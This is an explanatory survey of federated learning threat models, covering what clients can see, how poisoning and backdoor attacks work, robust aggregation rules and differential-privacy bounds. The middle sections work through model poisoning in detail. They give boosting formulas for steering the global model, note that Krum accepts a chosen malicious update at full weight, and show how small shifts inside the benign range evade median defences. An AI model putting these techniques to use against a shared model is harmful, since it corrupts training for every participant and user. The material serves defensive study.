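# Federated learning threat models: what a client knows about its local model and about the global model

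## What a client sees in a round of federated learning

Federated learning is a method for training one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participating device or organisation is called a client. A client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result, but not the data, to a central server. The server combines these results into a shared model and sends it out for another round of training. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) traces the term to a 2016 paper by McMahan and colleagues, and describes the use of federated learning by Google in the Gboard phone keyboard and by Apple in the QuickType keyboard and the voice classifier for "Hey Siri".

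Federated learning has two main settings. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues give rough figures of a million to ten billion devices in the population, from which the server draws 50 to 5,000 for each round. A device will probably take part only once in a given training task, and 5% or more of the devices in a round drop out. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations, typically 2 to 100 hospitals, banks or data centres. They are nearly always online and can take part in every round. Controlling a single client may therefore matter much more among five hospitals than among millions of phones.

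A threat model describes who might attack a system, what that attacker can see and what they can change. Attacks by clients depend heavily on the fact that, in ordinary federated learning, a client sees the global model as well as its own local one. Every client that the server selects for a round downloads the complete global parameters as they stood at the end of the previous round. There are other things the client doesn't know, and the easiest way to find them is to follow one round through.

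### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues proposed the standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg). *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses $w^t$ for the global model at the start of round $t$ and $D_n$ for the data of client $n$.

The server first selects clients from those that meet its conditions. For example, a phone may have to be idle, plugged in and on unmetered Wi-Fi. A selected client knows that it is taking part but isn't told which other clients are.

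In the broadcast step that follows, each selected client downloads $w^t$ in full, along with a training program that specifies the local calculation. Anyone with full control of the device can read both, and so knows the model's architecture, the value of every parameter and the training procedure.

The client now trains. In the simplest case it takes a single step of gradient descent:

$$w_n^{t+1} = w^t - \eta\,\nabla L(w^t; D_n)$$

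Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of the model's errors on the client's data. Its gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so the client steps the opposite way, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. Clients often take several such steps, each on a small sample of their data, before they report back. The result, $w_n^{t+1}$, is the client's local model. Whoever controls the client has access to everything in this stage, including the data, the gradients, the intermediate versions and the finished local model. Avent and colleagues point out that a phone does not use these half-trained models for the predictions its owner sees, since the developer releases a tested model later. The half-trained models' parameters are still on the device, however.

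The client sends back its update, the difference $\Delta_n = w_n^{t+1} - w^t$. It may instead send the whole local model, from which the server can compute the update because it knows $w^t$. A malicious client can send any numbers it likes.

Finally the server averages the local models, giving each client a weight in proportion to the amount of data it holds:

$$w^{t+1} = \sum_n \frac{|D_n|}{|D|}\, w_n^{t+1}$$

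The symbol $|D_n|$ stands for the number of records at client $n$, and $|D|$ for the total over the clients in the round. Because the weights add up to one, the formula can also take this form:

$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \sum_n \frac{|D_n|}{|D|}\,\Delta_n$$

The new global model is the old one plus the weighted average of the updates. If all clients have the same amount of data, the average is unweighted.

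Clients see nothing of this last stage. A client may not know whether the server used its update. Avent and colleagues describe a proposal by Bonawitz and colleagues in which the server requests updates from 30% more clients than it needs and discards the late ones. The basic protocol has no step in which the server tells clients whether it discarded their updates. A client knows its own $|D_n|$, but it knows $|D|$ only if the server announces it. The server cannot count a client's records because it never sees them. Enthoven and Al-Ars (2020), in *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies*, describe a poisoning attack in which a client gains influence over the average by declaring a very large number of samples.

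Suppose the global model has one parameter, equal to 1.00, and three hospitals A, B and C hold 100, 300 and 600 records. After local training, their models are 1.40, 0.90 and 1.10. The server computes 0.1 × 1.40 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 1.10 = 1.07. Hospital A sees 1.00 and 1.40 during this round, and 1.07 when the next one starts. If it knows that it holds a tenth of the data, it can attribute 0.04 of the change to itself and 0.03 to the others together. It cannot tell that B lowered the average by 0.03 and C raised it by 0.06, because any other pair of contributions with the same sum would also have produced 1.07.

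Some deployed systems add secure aggregation at this stage, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but nothing more about any individual update. The server sees much less as a result, but clients see as much as before because the server still broadcasts the new global model in readable form. Secure aggregation also has a security drawback. Avent and colleagues warn that mechanisms that protect privacy can make attacks harder to detect and correct.

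### Who can read what

Avent and colleagues set out the possible attackers in a table with four access points: the clients, the server, the outputs of training and the deployed model. They define a malicious client as someone with root access, or complete administrative control of the device, whether they own it or have broken into it. Such a client can read everything the server sends it during any round it joins, and Avent and colleagues explicitly include the model iterates, which are the successive versions of the global model. A malicious client can also tamper with training. An honest-but-curious client follows the protocol and only studies what it receives, but in the table it has the same view as a malicious client. A malicious client can therefore see more only if it can use its influence over the model to provoke a revealing response.

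The server's entry is much wider and covers all the messages that clients send, including updates, in all rounds. Engineers and analysts may see the results of several training runs with different settings. The last entry covers the rest of the world. Once a developer ships the finished model to hundreds of millions of devices, a person with partial control of one device can query the model, and a person with full control can read its parameters. The final model is therefore often not secret. Taking part in training also gives a client access to earlier versions of the model and a chance to affect later ones.

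*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López et al., 2022) gives similar lists of what the client and the server know. Its "client-side knowledge" consists of the parameters of the aggregated model, the parameters of the client's own local model and the client's own dataset. Anything about other clients' data or labels is listed separately as extra knowledge that an attack has to assume. The server knows the global model after every round, each client's trained model or gradients, which clients took part in each round, the labels each client owns and sometimes the size of each client's dataset. The server's list applies only without secure aggregation, which would hide the clients' individual models from the server.

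### What stays out of the client's reach

The most basic gap in a client's knowledge is that the next global model, $w^{t+1}$, does not exist yet when the client sends its update. The average depends on every other update in the round, so even full access to the client's device cannot reveal it. The attacker can read a model in full, but it is an old one, a position Avent and colleagues call "stale whitebox". The lag may hardly matter to an attacker who only wants to study the model. It matters more to one who wants to push $w^{t+1}$ toward particular values, because that attacker must guess what everyone else is about to send. How much a wrong guess matters depends on how far the model moves in a round, and this distance usually shrinks as training settles.

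A client also misses the rounds for which the server does not select it. Avent and colleagues put the training of a cross-device model at 500 to 10,000 rounds, so a phone that takes part once receives only one version of the global model out of hundreds or thousands. A cross-silo client may receive every version. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker who controls one or two clients and receives the global model at every round. An attacker who controls many phones can see nearly as many versions, as long as the server keeps selecting some of them. Avent and colleagues accordingly distinguish collusion among clients in the same round from collusion in which past participants help future ones. They add that an attacker's ability to adapt from round to round matters mainly when the client can return for another round.

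In FedAvg, clients communicate only with the server and receive no messages from each other. Peer-to-peer variants lack this protection because they have no server and neighbouring clients exchange model parameters directly. Recent threat models mostly include this limit on what a client can see. In *FLAegis* (2025), a defence against poisoning, malicious clients can read their own updates and perhaps those of fellow attackers, but not those of benign clients. Shaaban and colleagues make the same assumption and show how an attacker can work around it. Their malicious clients first train as the protocol requires and send the results to a coordinating machine, which uses them as a sample of what the benign clients are probably sending. How well the sample represents the benign updates depends on how similar the clients' data are.

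The limit is also less strict than it sounds, because the global model contains some information about every client's contribution. *PRoVeFL* (2026), a design for private and verifiable aggregation, lists as one threat a client that compares successive global models to learn about an honest client's update. In the toy case above, hospital A could have worked out C's contribution exactly if B had dropped out and A had known the weights.

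A client may not know how the server combines the updates. To defend against poisoning, a server may replace the weighted average with a robust aggregation rule, such as one that discards extreme values of each parameter before averaging. The server runs this rule itself and does not need to tell the clients. Published attacks differ on whether the attacker knows the rule. According to *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)* (2025), many studies give the attacker this knowledge in addition to what a client normally has. In the attack by Shaaban and colleagues, the coordinating machine is given both the rule and the defence, and simulates the server to test poisoned updates before sending them. This assumption may be fair for a system with published code, but a study of a proprietary service needs to justify it.

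### Designs that change the view

Avent and colleagues write that in typical systems the server and the selected clients can all see the iterates, the successive versions of the model. Hiding them from clients requires additional protection. One proposal is to run the client's share of the training inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor that the device's owner cannot read. Another is for the server to keep the key and send the model under homomorphic encryption, which lets clients compute on it without decrypting it. Other designs limit what a client sees as a side effect. In personalised federated learning, clients share information but each ends with its own model. In vertical learning, clients hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a shop in one town might, and each has only the parameters for its own facts. Split learning divides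 a network into parts, so a client runs only some of its layers.

| Design | What someone in control of a client can read | What they cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | The full global model in each round the client joins; its own data, local model and update | Other clients' data and updates; the next global model until a later broadcast |
| Personalised federated learning | Whatever the clients share during training; the client's own final model | The other clients' final models |
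| Vertical or split learning | The client's own data; the parameters for its own features or layers | The parameters that the other parties hold |
| Training inside a TEE on the client | The client's own data; the global model and the update in encrypted form | The parameters of the global model and of the local model, as long as the TEE holds |
| Homomorphic encryption with the server's key | The client's own data; the global model and the update in encrypted form | The parameters of the global model and of the local model, as long as the key stays with the server |

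In the last two rows, the client cannot read even its own local model. A local model is the global model $w^t$ plus a few training steps, so letting the client read it would reveal most of what hiding the global model is meant to protect.

### What the attacker is after

How much any of these gaps matters depends on the attacker's aim, and Enthoven and Al-Ars distinguish four. An attacker may try to reconstruct training records, or to infer something about them, such as whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference) or what most of the records have in common. An attacker may also try to corrupt the model (poisoning) or, without interfering with training, craft inputs that the finished model gets wrong (evasion).

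Avent and colleagues divide poisoning further by its scope. An untargeted attack is meant to ruin the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour on a few inputs and leaves the rest unaffected. For instance, it could make an image classifier label green cars as birds whenever a small visual mark appears in the picture. This hidden fault is called a backdoor, and the mark that activates it is called the trigger.

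Different knowledge is useful for each of these aims. A poisoner would benefit from knowing the other clients' updates and the aggregation rule, but can't be certain of either. An attacker trying to infer other clients' data does best with a long run of successive global models, which a hospital in a cross-silo federation has but a single phone does not. An attacker attempting evasion needs the model the victim uses, which may not be the global model.

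### White-box, grey-box or black-box?

Security researchers usually summarize what an attacker knows about a model with one of three labels. White-box access means that the attacker knows the model's parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access falls between the two, where the attacker knows some of the parameters or knows a related model. Researchers disagree about which label fits a client in federated learning, and have used all three in published work.

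White-box is the most common term for a client's access. Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022) state in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* that every member of the federation has white-box access because participants know the architecture and the parameters. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues and *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)* use the term in the same way. Enthoven and Al-Ars also apply it to clients in FedAvg, because these clients have a full description of the model. However, they define a white-box attacker as one with complete knowledge of the system apart from the private data. A client that cannot see the other updates, and perhaps not the aggregation rule either, does not meet this definition.

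*Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) classifies the same client as grey-box. In its definitions, a white-box attacker can inspect the parameters of the current round, a grey-box attacker can inspect the model in some particular state, possibly a historical one, and a black-box attacker has no access. Li and colleagues call grey-box the most general setting because participants receive the global model for training in each iteration. This reasoning is a little hard to follow, because a client training in round $t$ already holds the model that the server distributed for that round. It makes sense if "the current round" refers to the model that the round will produce, in which case grey-box means the same thing as the "stale whitebox" of Avent and colleagues.

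Shaaban and colleagues also use the label grey-box, but for a different reason. Their attacker receives the global model every round and knows the aggregation rule and the defence, so the label would be white-box if it depended only on access to the model's parameters. They choose grey-box because the attacker cannot see the benign clients' data or updates, not because of the model's age.

The label also changes when the target is another client's model. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) studies participants who craft inputs to deceive each other's models, such as a message written to slip past another member's spam filter. It labels the attacker's view of the victim's model by training method. The view is black-box if every client trains alone, white-box under FedAvg, because every client ends with the same model, and grey-box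 under FedEM, a personalised method. An outsider who never joined has a black-box view in every case. Attack results on image data matched this ordering, with FedAvg clients the easiest to fool. Of these works, this paper uses the labels most carefully, because it specifies both the model under attack and the process that produced it.

Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, consider a similar attacker and call the position black-box. Their system is FedProx, a variant of FedAvg in which each client minimises its own loss plus a penalty, $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w^t \rVert^2$, that grows as the local model $w$ moves away from the global model $w^t$. They reason, correctly, that the victim's parameters need not equal the attacker's. But a client needs $w^t$ to compute the penalty, so the attacker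 must have held the global model while taking part, and the penalty is meant to keep the victim's model near it. An attacker who knows a model closely related to the target has grey-box access on the usual definition. Their attacker chooses to use only its own model and data, and "black-box" describes that choice better than what a FedProx client could know.

Suri and colleagues distinguish the access a participant has from the access an attack needs. They say that participants have white-box access, but the inference attacks they design are black-box and need only the model's outputs. One of these attacks uses the outputs after every round. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes an adversary whose knowledge grows from black-box to white-box over the rounds.

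The papers largely agree on what a FedAvg client receives, but they use the same few terms to describe access to different models at different times. An ordinary client has white-box access to $w^t$ in every round it joins. It has at best grey-box access to $w^{t+1}$ and to the other clients' local models, since it knows only the starting model they share. It has no direct access to anyone else's data. An attack that succeeds in a "white-box" experiment may therefore have used only the last broadcast, or it may have used the benign clients' updates, which no ordinary client sees.

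## What a client can calculate about the global model, and what can be proved

A client that receives two successive global models can calculate exactly how far all the other clients together moved the model between them. The calculation is a subtraction. Let $p_n = |D_n|/|D|$ be the weight of client $n$ in the average, and let $\Delta_n^t$ be its update in round $t$. For one particular client, $m$, the change in the global model has two parts:

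$$w^{t+1} - w^t = p_m\Delta_m^t + \sum_{n\neq m} p_n\Delta_n^t$$

The client holds both models and its own update. If it also knows its weight, it can subtract its own part:

$$R^t = w^{t+1} - w^t - p_m\Delta_m^t$$

What remains, $R^t$, is the weighted sum of everyone else's updates. The client gets one such sum for every parameter of the model.

Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data train a model with one parameter, so each client's update has a weight of 0.1. The global parameter goes from 2.00 to 2.12, and one client's own update was +0.30. That client contributed 0.03 of the change, which leaves 0.09 for the other nine, so their updates average +0.10. As with the three hospitals earlier, the client can't tell how much each of the others contributed.

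The subtraction is less reliable for a client that misses rounds, because it then has to divide one long change among rounds it did not see. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, suggest assuming that the others contributed equally in every round. For a client that took part in round $t'$ and returns in round $t$, the estimate is

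$$\hat R = \frac{w^t - w^{t'} - p_m\Delta_m^{t'}}{t - t'}$$

The printed formula subtracts the client's whole update, but the averaging rule implies subtracting the weighted one. Suppose the model in the example goes from 2.00 to 2.12, then to 2.20 and 2.24, and the client takes part only in the first round. It sees 2.00 and 2.24 and estimates that the others contributed (0.24 − 0.03)/3 = 0.07 per round. They actually contributed 0.09, 0.08 and 0.04, so the estimate is nearly twice the most recent value. Because training usually slows down, a client that has been absent for a long time will tend to overestimate the others' most recent contribution.

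The client may also be wrong about its weight. If it assumes $q$ when the true weight is $p_m$, its result is off by $(p_m - q)\Delta_m^t$. In the example, a client that assumes 0.1 when the truth is 0.05 gets 0.09 for the others' contribution instead of 0.105. The server may also scale the average before adding it to the model. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) includes such a factor in its version of the algorithm, and a client that doesn't know the factor will misjudge its weight in the same way.

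### Aiming at a model that does not exist yet

The subtraction describes a finished round, but a poisoner has to aim at the result of the round in progress. Bhagoji and colleagues study an attacker who controls a single client and cannot see the others' updates. Their simplest estimate of the next global model leaves the other clients out altogether:

$$\hat w^{t+1} = w^t + p_m\Delta_m^t$$

Suppose the attacker starts from $w^t$ and trains a model $\tilde w$ that behaves as it wants. If it sends the plain difference $\tilde w - w^t$, the server multiplies this by $p_m$ and most of the effect disappears. The attacker can cancel the weight by multiplying the difference by $1/p_m$ first, which Bhagoji and colleagues call explicit boosting. With $\Delta_m^t = (\tilde w - w^t)/p_m$, the estimate becomes

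$$\hat w^{t+1} = w^t + p_m\cdot\frac{\tilde w - w^t}{p_m} = \tilde w$$

If the other clients' updates really did cancel out, the attacker's local model would become the global model. They generally don't, so the attacker does better to include the result of the subtraction. To reach a target $\tilde w$ when it expects the others to contribute $\hat R$, it sends

$$\Delta_m^t = \frac{\tilde w - w^t - \hat R}{p_m}$$

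In the example, the global model is now 2.12 and the attacking client wants it to be 1.50, a change of −0.62. If the client ignores the other nine clients, it sends −0.62/0.1 = −6.2. If those nine repeat their contribution of 0.09, the model becomes 2.12 − 0.62 + 0.09 = 1.59. If the client instead subtracts its estimate of their contribution, 0.09, it sends (−0.62 − 0.09)/0.1 = −7.1, and the same contribution from the others brings the model to 1.50.

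An error in this forecast does limited harm to the attacker. The model misses the target by the difference between what the others actually contribute and what the client expected, and boosting doesn't magnify that difference. If the nine average +0.05 this time instead of +0.10, the model lands at 1.455. An error in the client's assumed weight does more harm. If a client sends −7.1 because it assumes its weight is 0.1, but the true weight is 0.05, it moves the model by only −0.355. With the others contributing 0.105, the model ends at 1.87, less than halfway to the target.

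If the attacker knew the other updates exactly, it could hit any target. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues repeat a short proof of this from a 2017 paper by Blanchard and colleagues. For any weighted sum in which client $m$ has a non-zero weight, and any desired result $U$, the client sends

$$\Delta_m = \frac{1}{p_m}\Big(U - \sum_{n\neq m}p_n\Delta_n\Big)$$

and the sum equals $U$. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues call full knowledge of the others' updates unrealistic, but argue that a client can estimate their sum accurately when the model is close to convergence, since updates are then small and similar from one round to the next. That is also when the attacker has the least need for the estimate, because ignoring a small sum costs little. The estimate should be most useful earlier in training, provided that the other clients' updates are large but still fairly steady. Bhagoji and colleagues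 did find that it helped their attack in the first few rounds.

The estimate helped only when the attacker used it before training. The attacker starts its malicious training from $w^t + \hat R$, the point to which it expects the other clients to move the model. It could instead train from $w^t$ and subtract $\hat R/p_m$ from the boosted update afterwards. With one parameter and a fixed target, both methods give −7.1. In a neural network, the training result depends on the starting point, so the two methods produce different updates.

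When a single attack is meant only to stop the global model from converging, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues expect the distortion to last a few rounds, possibly only one. The benign clients train on the damaged model in the next round, and their updates correct it. An attacker who wants a lasting effect therefore has to keep participating or choose a change that the other clients' training doesn't reverse.

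Boosting also makes an update conspicuously large, so the simplest countermeasure is to limit the size of updates. If the server scales down any update larger than 0.5, the attacker's −7.1 becomes −0.5, which moves the model by −0.05. The others add 0.09, and the model ends at 2.16, further from the attacker's target than before. With a limit of $B$, no client can move the model by more than $p_m B$ in a round, however much it knows. Several attackers can still combine their updates. Two attackers at −0.5 each and eight benign clients at +0.10 would lower the model by 0.02 per round. The later tests of such limits show how far this arithmetic holds for real networks.

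### Aggregation rules that tolerate a minority

A size limit shrinks a false update, but the update still counts toward the aggregate. Robust aggregation aims to remove nearly all of its influence, and three rules for this appear in much of the literature. The table applies them to the updates 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and −6.2, where −6.2 is malicious. The four benign updates average 0.15.

| Rule | What the server does with $n$ updates | Malicious clients allowed | Result in the example |
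|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all updates | None | −1.12 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the middle value of each parameter separately | Fewer than half | 0.1 |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, drops the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest values and averages the rest | At most $k$, where $k$ is less than half of $n$ | 0.13 (with $k=1$) |
| Krum | Adds up each update's distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest total | At most $f$, where $n \ge 2f+3$ | 0.1 or 0.2 (with $f=1$) |

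If fewer than half the values are malicious, the median stays within the benign range, because the middle of the sorted list can't lie below or above every benign value. The same argument works for the trimmed mean. With at most $k$ malicious values, any that survive the trimming must lie between two benign values. Krum compares whole updates. In the example, it scores each update by its total distance to its two nearest neighbours. This total is 0.1 for each benign update and 12.6 for the malicious one, so the server picks one of the four benign updates.

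Proving that training converges takes further assumptions. Yin and colleagues, whom Bhagoji and colleagues cite for the median, assume that all benign clients draw their data from the same distribution. Blanchard and colleagues, who proposed Krum, assume that benign updates are independent, unbiased estimates of one true gradient, and that their random spread is small compared with that gradient. This last condition fails near the end of training, because the gradient approaches zero. Bhagoji and colleagues note that the conditions on the loss generally do not hold for neural networks, for which the evidence of robustness is only empirical.

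Even when the guarantee holds, an attacker can do damage within the benign range. The median of the four benign updates is 0.15, and the malicious client lowered the median to 0.1. Sending 0.0 instead of −6.2 would have had the same effect and attracted less attention. If the attacker achieves a shift of only 0.05 in each of a million parameters, the total displacement has a Euclidean length of $0.05 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 50$, and the attacker can repeat it every round.

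A malicious client has more room to shift the result when clients have different kinds of data. Suppose the benign updates are −0.4, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, which again average 0.15, and the malicious client still sends −6.2. The median is now −0.1 and the trimmed mean −0.03. Both are within the benign range, as guaranteed, but they move the model in the opposite direction to the benign average. The server can't easily fix this by trimming more, because it would then discard updates from honest clients with unusual data.

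The limit on the share of attackers applies to each round separately. With ten clients in a round, Krum's condition allows three malicious ones. If a fifth of a large population of phones is malicious and the server selects ten at random each round, more than three of the ten will be malicious in about 12% of rounds.

The convergence results concern the model's overall performance, so they don't rule out a targeted attack, which leaves that performance intact. Bhagoji and colleagues planted targeted errors under both Krum and the median. Under Krum, the attacker doesn't even need to boost the malicious update, because the server adds the chosen update at full weight. If Krum selects the malicious update, the attacker's local model becomes the global model.

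Robust rules also change what a client can learn by subtracting one global model from the next. If the server uses the median, the difference is the median update, and a client cannot recover the sum of the other clients' updates from it. With Krum, the difference is one client's entire update. Every client that receives both models can calculate that update exactly, although it may not know whose it is. Krum can therefore reveal more about one client than averaging would, and that client may well be honest.

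### A limit that holds whatever the client knows

User-level differential privacy limits what anyone can infer about a single client from everything they observe. Let $S$ be the collection of all clients' datasets and $S'$ the same collection with one client's entire dataset removed. Let $M$ be the randomised training procedure, and let its output be every global model that it broadcasts. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private at the user level if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set of possible outputs $O$,

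$$\Pr[M(S)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S')\in O] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the client's participation hardly changes the probability of anything an observer might see. The term $\delta$ allows for a very small probability of failure. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) gives the same definition for neighbouring datasets in general. Much of the literature applies it to datasets that differ in one record, which is a weaker guarantee for a client that holds thousands of records.

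The guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's knowledge, because the inequality has to hold for every possible pair $S$ and $S'$. It holds even when the attacker knows the complete data of every client but one. Further calculation, such as subtracting one global model from the next, doesn't weaken the guarantee either, because applying a function to outputs it already covers cannot increase $\varepsilon$.

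If $\delta$ is zero, this means by Bayes' rule that an observer who sees the models can multiply its prior odds that the client took part by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, someone who starts at 50% can reach at most 73%. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is 99.97%, which allows near certainty. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites published results on the CIFAR-10 image set in which the best private model reached only 60% accuracy at $\varepsilon \approx 1$ and needed $\varepsilon \approx 8$ to pass 80%. Those figures are for protecting single records, and protecting a client's whole dataset is harder.

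To achieve the guarantee, the server caps the size of each update, averages the capped updates and adds Gaussian noise before it broadcasts the result. The usual proof measures how far apart two output distributions $P$ and $Q$ are by their Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$:

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

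If one client can shift the average by at most $a$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence for one round is at most $\alpha a^2/2\sigma^2$. Over $T$ rounds, the total is at most $T\alpha a^2/2\sigma^2$. This bound holds even if a malicious client chooses each update after studying all the earlier models. Adding $\ln(1/\delta)/(\alpha-1)$ converts the total into an ordinary $\varepsilon$, and the analyst picks the $\alpha$ that gives the lowest $\varepsilon$.

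In the example with ten clients and a cap of 0.5, one client can shift the average by 0.05, provided the server always divides by ten. Adding noise with a standard deviation ten times this shift, or 0.5, in every round gives $\varepsilon \approx 5.3$ over 100 rounds with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. But that is four times the whole movement from 2.00 to 2.12. The client could still subtract, but the noise would hide the 0.09 it was looking for, along with most of the training signal. With ten thousand clients in a round, the same guarantee needs a standard deviation of only 0.0005. User-level privacy is therefore much more practical with thousands of phones than with a few hospitals.

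The server in this design sees the updates before it adds the noise, so clients have to trust the server. The guarantee protects them only from one another and from outsiders. The same inequality limits poisoning by a single client. If a fault would appear in the model with probability 1% without that client, then at $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$ the client can raise that probability to at most 2.7%. At $\varepsilon = 5.3$ the multiplier $e^\varepsilon$ is about 200, so the bound exceeds 100% and has no effect.

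### What hiding the intermediate models adds

The total privacy loss of $T\alpha a^2/2\sigma^2$ assumes that the observer sees every intermediate model. This is reasonable for a client in ordinary federated averaging, especially one that takes part in every round. The same noise might give a stronger guarantee if a system could hide those models and publish only the last one, which is called the hidden-state setting.

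Consider a client that shifts the model by $a$ in one round, after which the server keeps adding fresh noise. An observer who sees the model straight after that round faces noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. One who sees it only after $K$ rounds of noise, counting the first, faces a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{K}$, and the divergence falls to $\alpha a^2/2K\sigma^2$. Feldman and colleagues proved that this improvement survives when training steps take place between the additions of noise, as long as each step is contractive. A step is contractive if it never moves two models further apart. For two starting models at distance $d$ that go through the same $K$ noisy contractive steps,

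$$D_\alpha(X_K\,\|\,X'_K) \le \frac{\alpha d^2}{2K\sigma^2}$$

This effect is called privacy amplification by iteration. The proof divides the distance $d$ into $K$ equal parts, and the noise in each step hides one part. Each part contributes $\alpha(d/K)^2/2\sigma^2$, and the bound is the sum of these $K$ contributions.

Gradient descent is contractive if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and smooth (its gradient changes at a limited rate $\beta$), and the learning rate is at most $2/\beta$. Feldman and colleagues also assume that no record can produce a gradient longer than $L$. For training that uses each of $n$ records once, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each gradient, the divergence due to the record in position $t$ is then at most

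$$\frac{2\alpha L^2}{\sigma^2\,(n+1-t)}$$

The bound for the first of 100 records is a hundred times smaller than the bound for the last. The last record gets no benefit because no later step hides its effect. The order of the records can be public.

The argument extends to rounds of federated averaging. If every client's local training is contractive, so is the average of their local models, because the distance between two averages is at most the average of the distances. A phone that took part early, in a single round, would gain the most privacy. But Feldman and colleagues state that their analysis requires intermediate computations to stay secret and rules out sharing intermediate updates, which they describe as a standard step in federated learning. A system therefore has to let clients train on a model they can't read to obtain this gain.

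A hospital that takes part in every round is in a worse position even if the models are hidden. Suppose it shifts the model by $a$ in the same direction each time. After $K$ rounds the shifts add up to $Ka$ and the noise to $\sigma\sqrt{K}$, so the divergence is

$$\frac{\alpha(Ka)^2}{2K\sigma^2} = \frac{K\alpha a^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This is exactly what the observer would have got from seeing all the models. The calculation uses an ordinary loss function with a constant pull in one direction. Hiding the models helps such a client only if something stops its influence from accumulating. In *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022), Altschuler and Talwar do this by confining the parameters to a bounded region. For convex and smooth losses, the total privacy loss then rises at first but levels off, however long training continues. Strong convexity, where the loss curves upwards everywhere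 by at least a fixed amount, has a similar effect because each step pulls different models closer together.

### Results for non-convex losses

Neural networks have non-convex losses, and a training step can then drive two nearby models apart, as when two balls start on either side of a ridge. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, extend the proof to this case. If one step can multiply the distance between two models by at most $c$, their argument for a single initial difference $d$ gives

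$$D_\alpha(X_K\,\|\,X'_K) \le \frac{\alpha d^2}{2\sigma^2\sum_{k=1}^{K}c^{-2k}}$$

The sum in the denominator measures how much the hidden steps help. Over 25 steps, it equals 25 if $c = 1$, which is Feldman and colleagues' result. If $c = 0.9$, as can happen with strong convexity, it is about 1,000. If $c = 1.1$, it is 4.7 and would stay below 4.8 with any number of hidden steps. Hidden steps can therefore still provide some amplification when the loss is non-convex, but the amount is limited.

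For records used in every step, Chien and Li again need a bounded region, and they show that the privacy loss also levels off. They don't need smoothness if the gradient is Hölder continuous, which is a weaker condition. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, had already proved that the privacy loss levels off without convexity or smoothness when training is confined to a region. According to Chien and Li, that bound relies heavily on each step using a random sample of the data. When every step uses all the data, the bound is no better than the one obtained by ignoring the training process and adding noise to the final model.

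None of these results can extend to every loss function. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) gives a counterexample for DP-SGD, the standard private training method, which clips each record's gradient and adds Gaussian noise at every step. The counterexample uses an artificial loss. At each step, its gradient function takes the previous parameter value, calculates how strongly that value suggests that the target record is present, and adds this evidence to a running total. The total is stored in the higher digits of the parameter, where the noise is too small to disturb it, so the final model contains the combined evidence from all the steps. In experiments of 10,000 training runs each, divided between datasets with and without the target, an observer who saw only the final model detected the target as well as the theory allows for an observer who sees the model at every step.

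This deliberately extreme construction needs a dataset of about ten billion identical records to write the total without exceeding the clipping limit. Annamalai leaves open whether ordinary neural network losses behave this way. Chien and Li see no contradiction with their theorem, because it requires a continuous gradient. The gradient in this construction depends on rounding a parameter to the nearest ten, so it jumps at the rounding points.

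In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) used privacy audits to test a setting closer to ordinary training. In a privacy audit, a simulated attacker tries to tell whether a target was in the training data, and its success rate gives a lower bound on the true $\varepsilon$. Their attacker chose the target's gradients before training and saw only the final model. When the target contributed to all 250 steps of training an image classifier, the lower bound matched the theoretical maximum for an attacker who sees the model after every step, which agrees with the calculation for the hospital above. When the target contributed only to every fifth or every twenty-fifth step, the lower bound fell short of that maximum.

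To test whether a stronger attacker could close that gap, Cebere and colleagues also let the attacker design the loss. Their artificial loss moves the model as far as clipping permits, in a direction that depends on which side of a threshold the model lies, so that a small early difference persists. When batches were large relative to the noise, these movements dominated the noise and hiding the models did not improve privacy. With small batches, the noise erased part of the difference, and the privacy loss settled at a lower level. It did not fall to zero, whereas the privacy loss from a single early contribution would do so under a convex loss. Cebere and colleagues note that Annamalai's construction implicitly assumes large batches and so does not cover the small-batch case.

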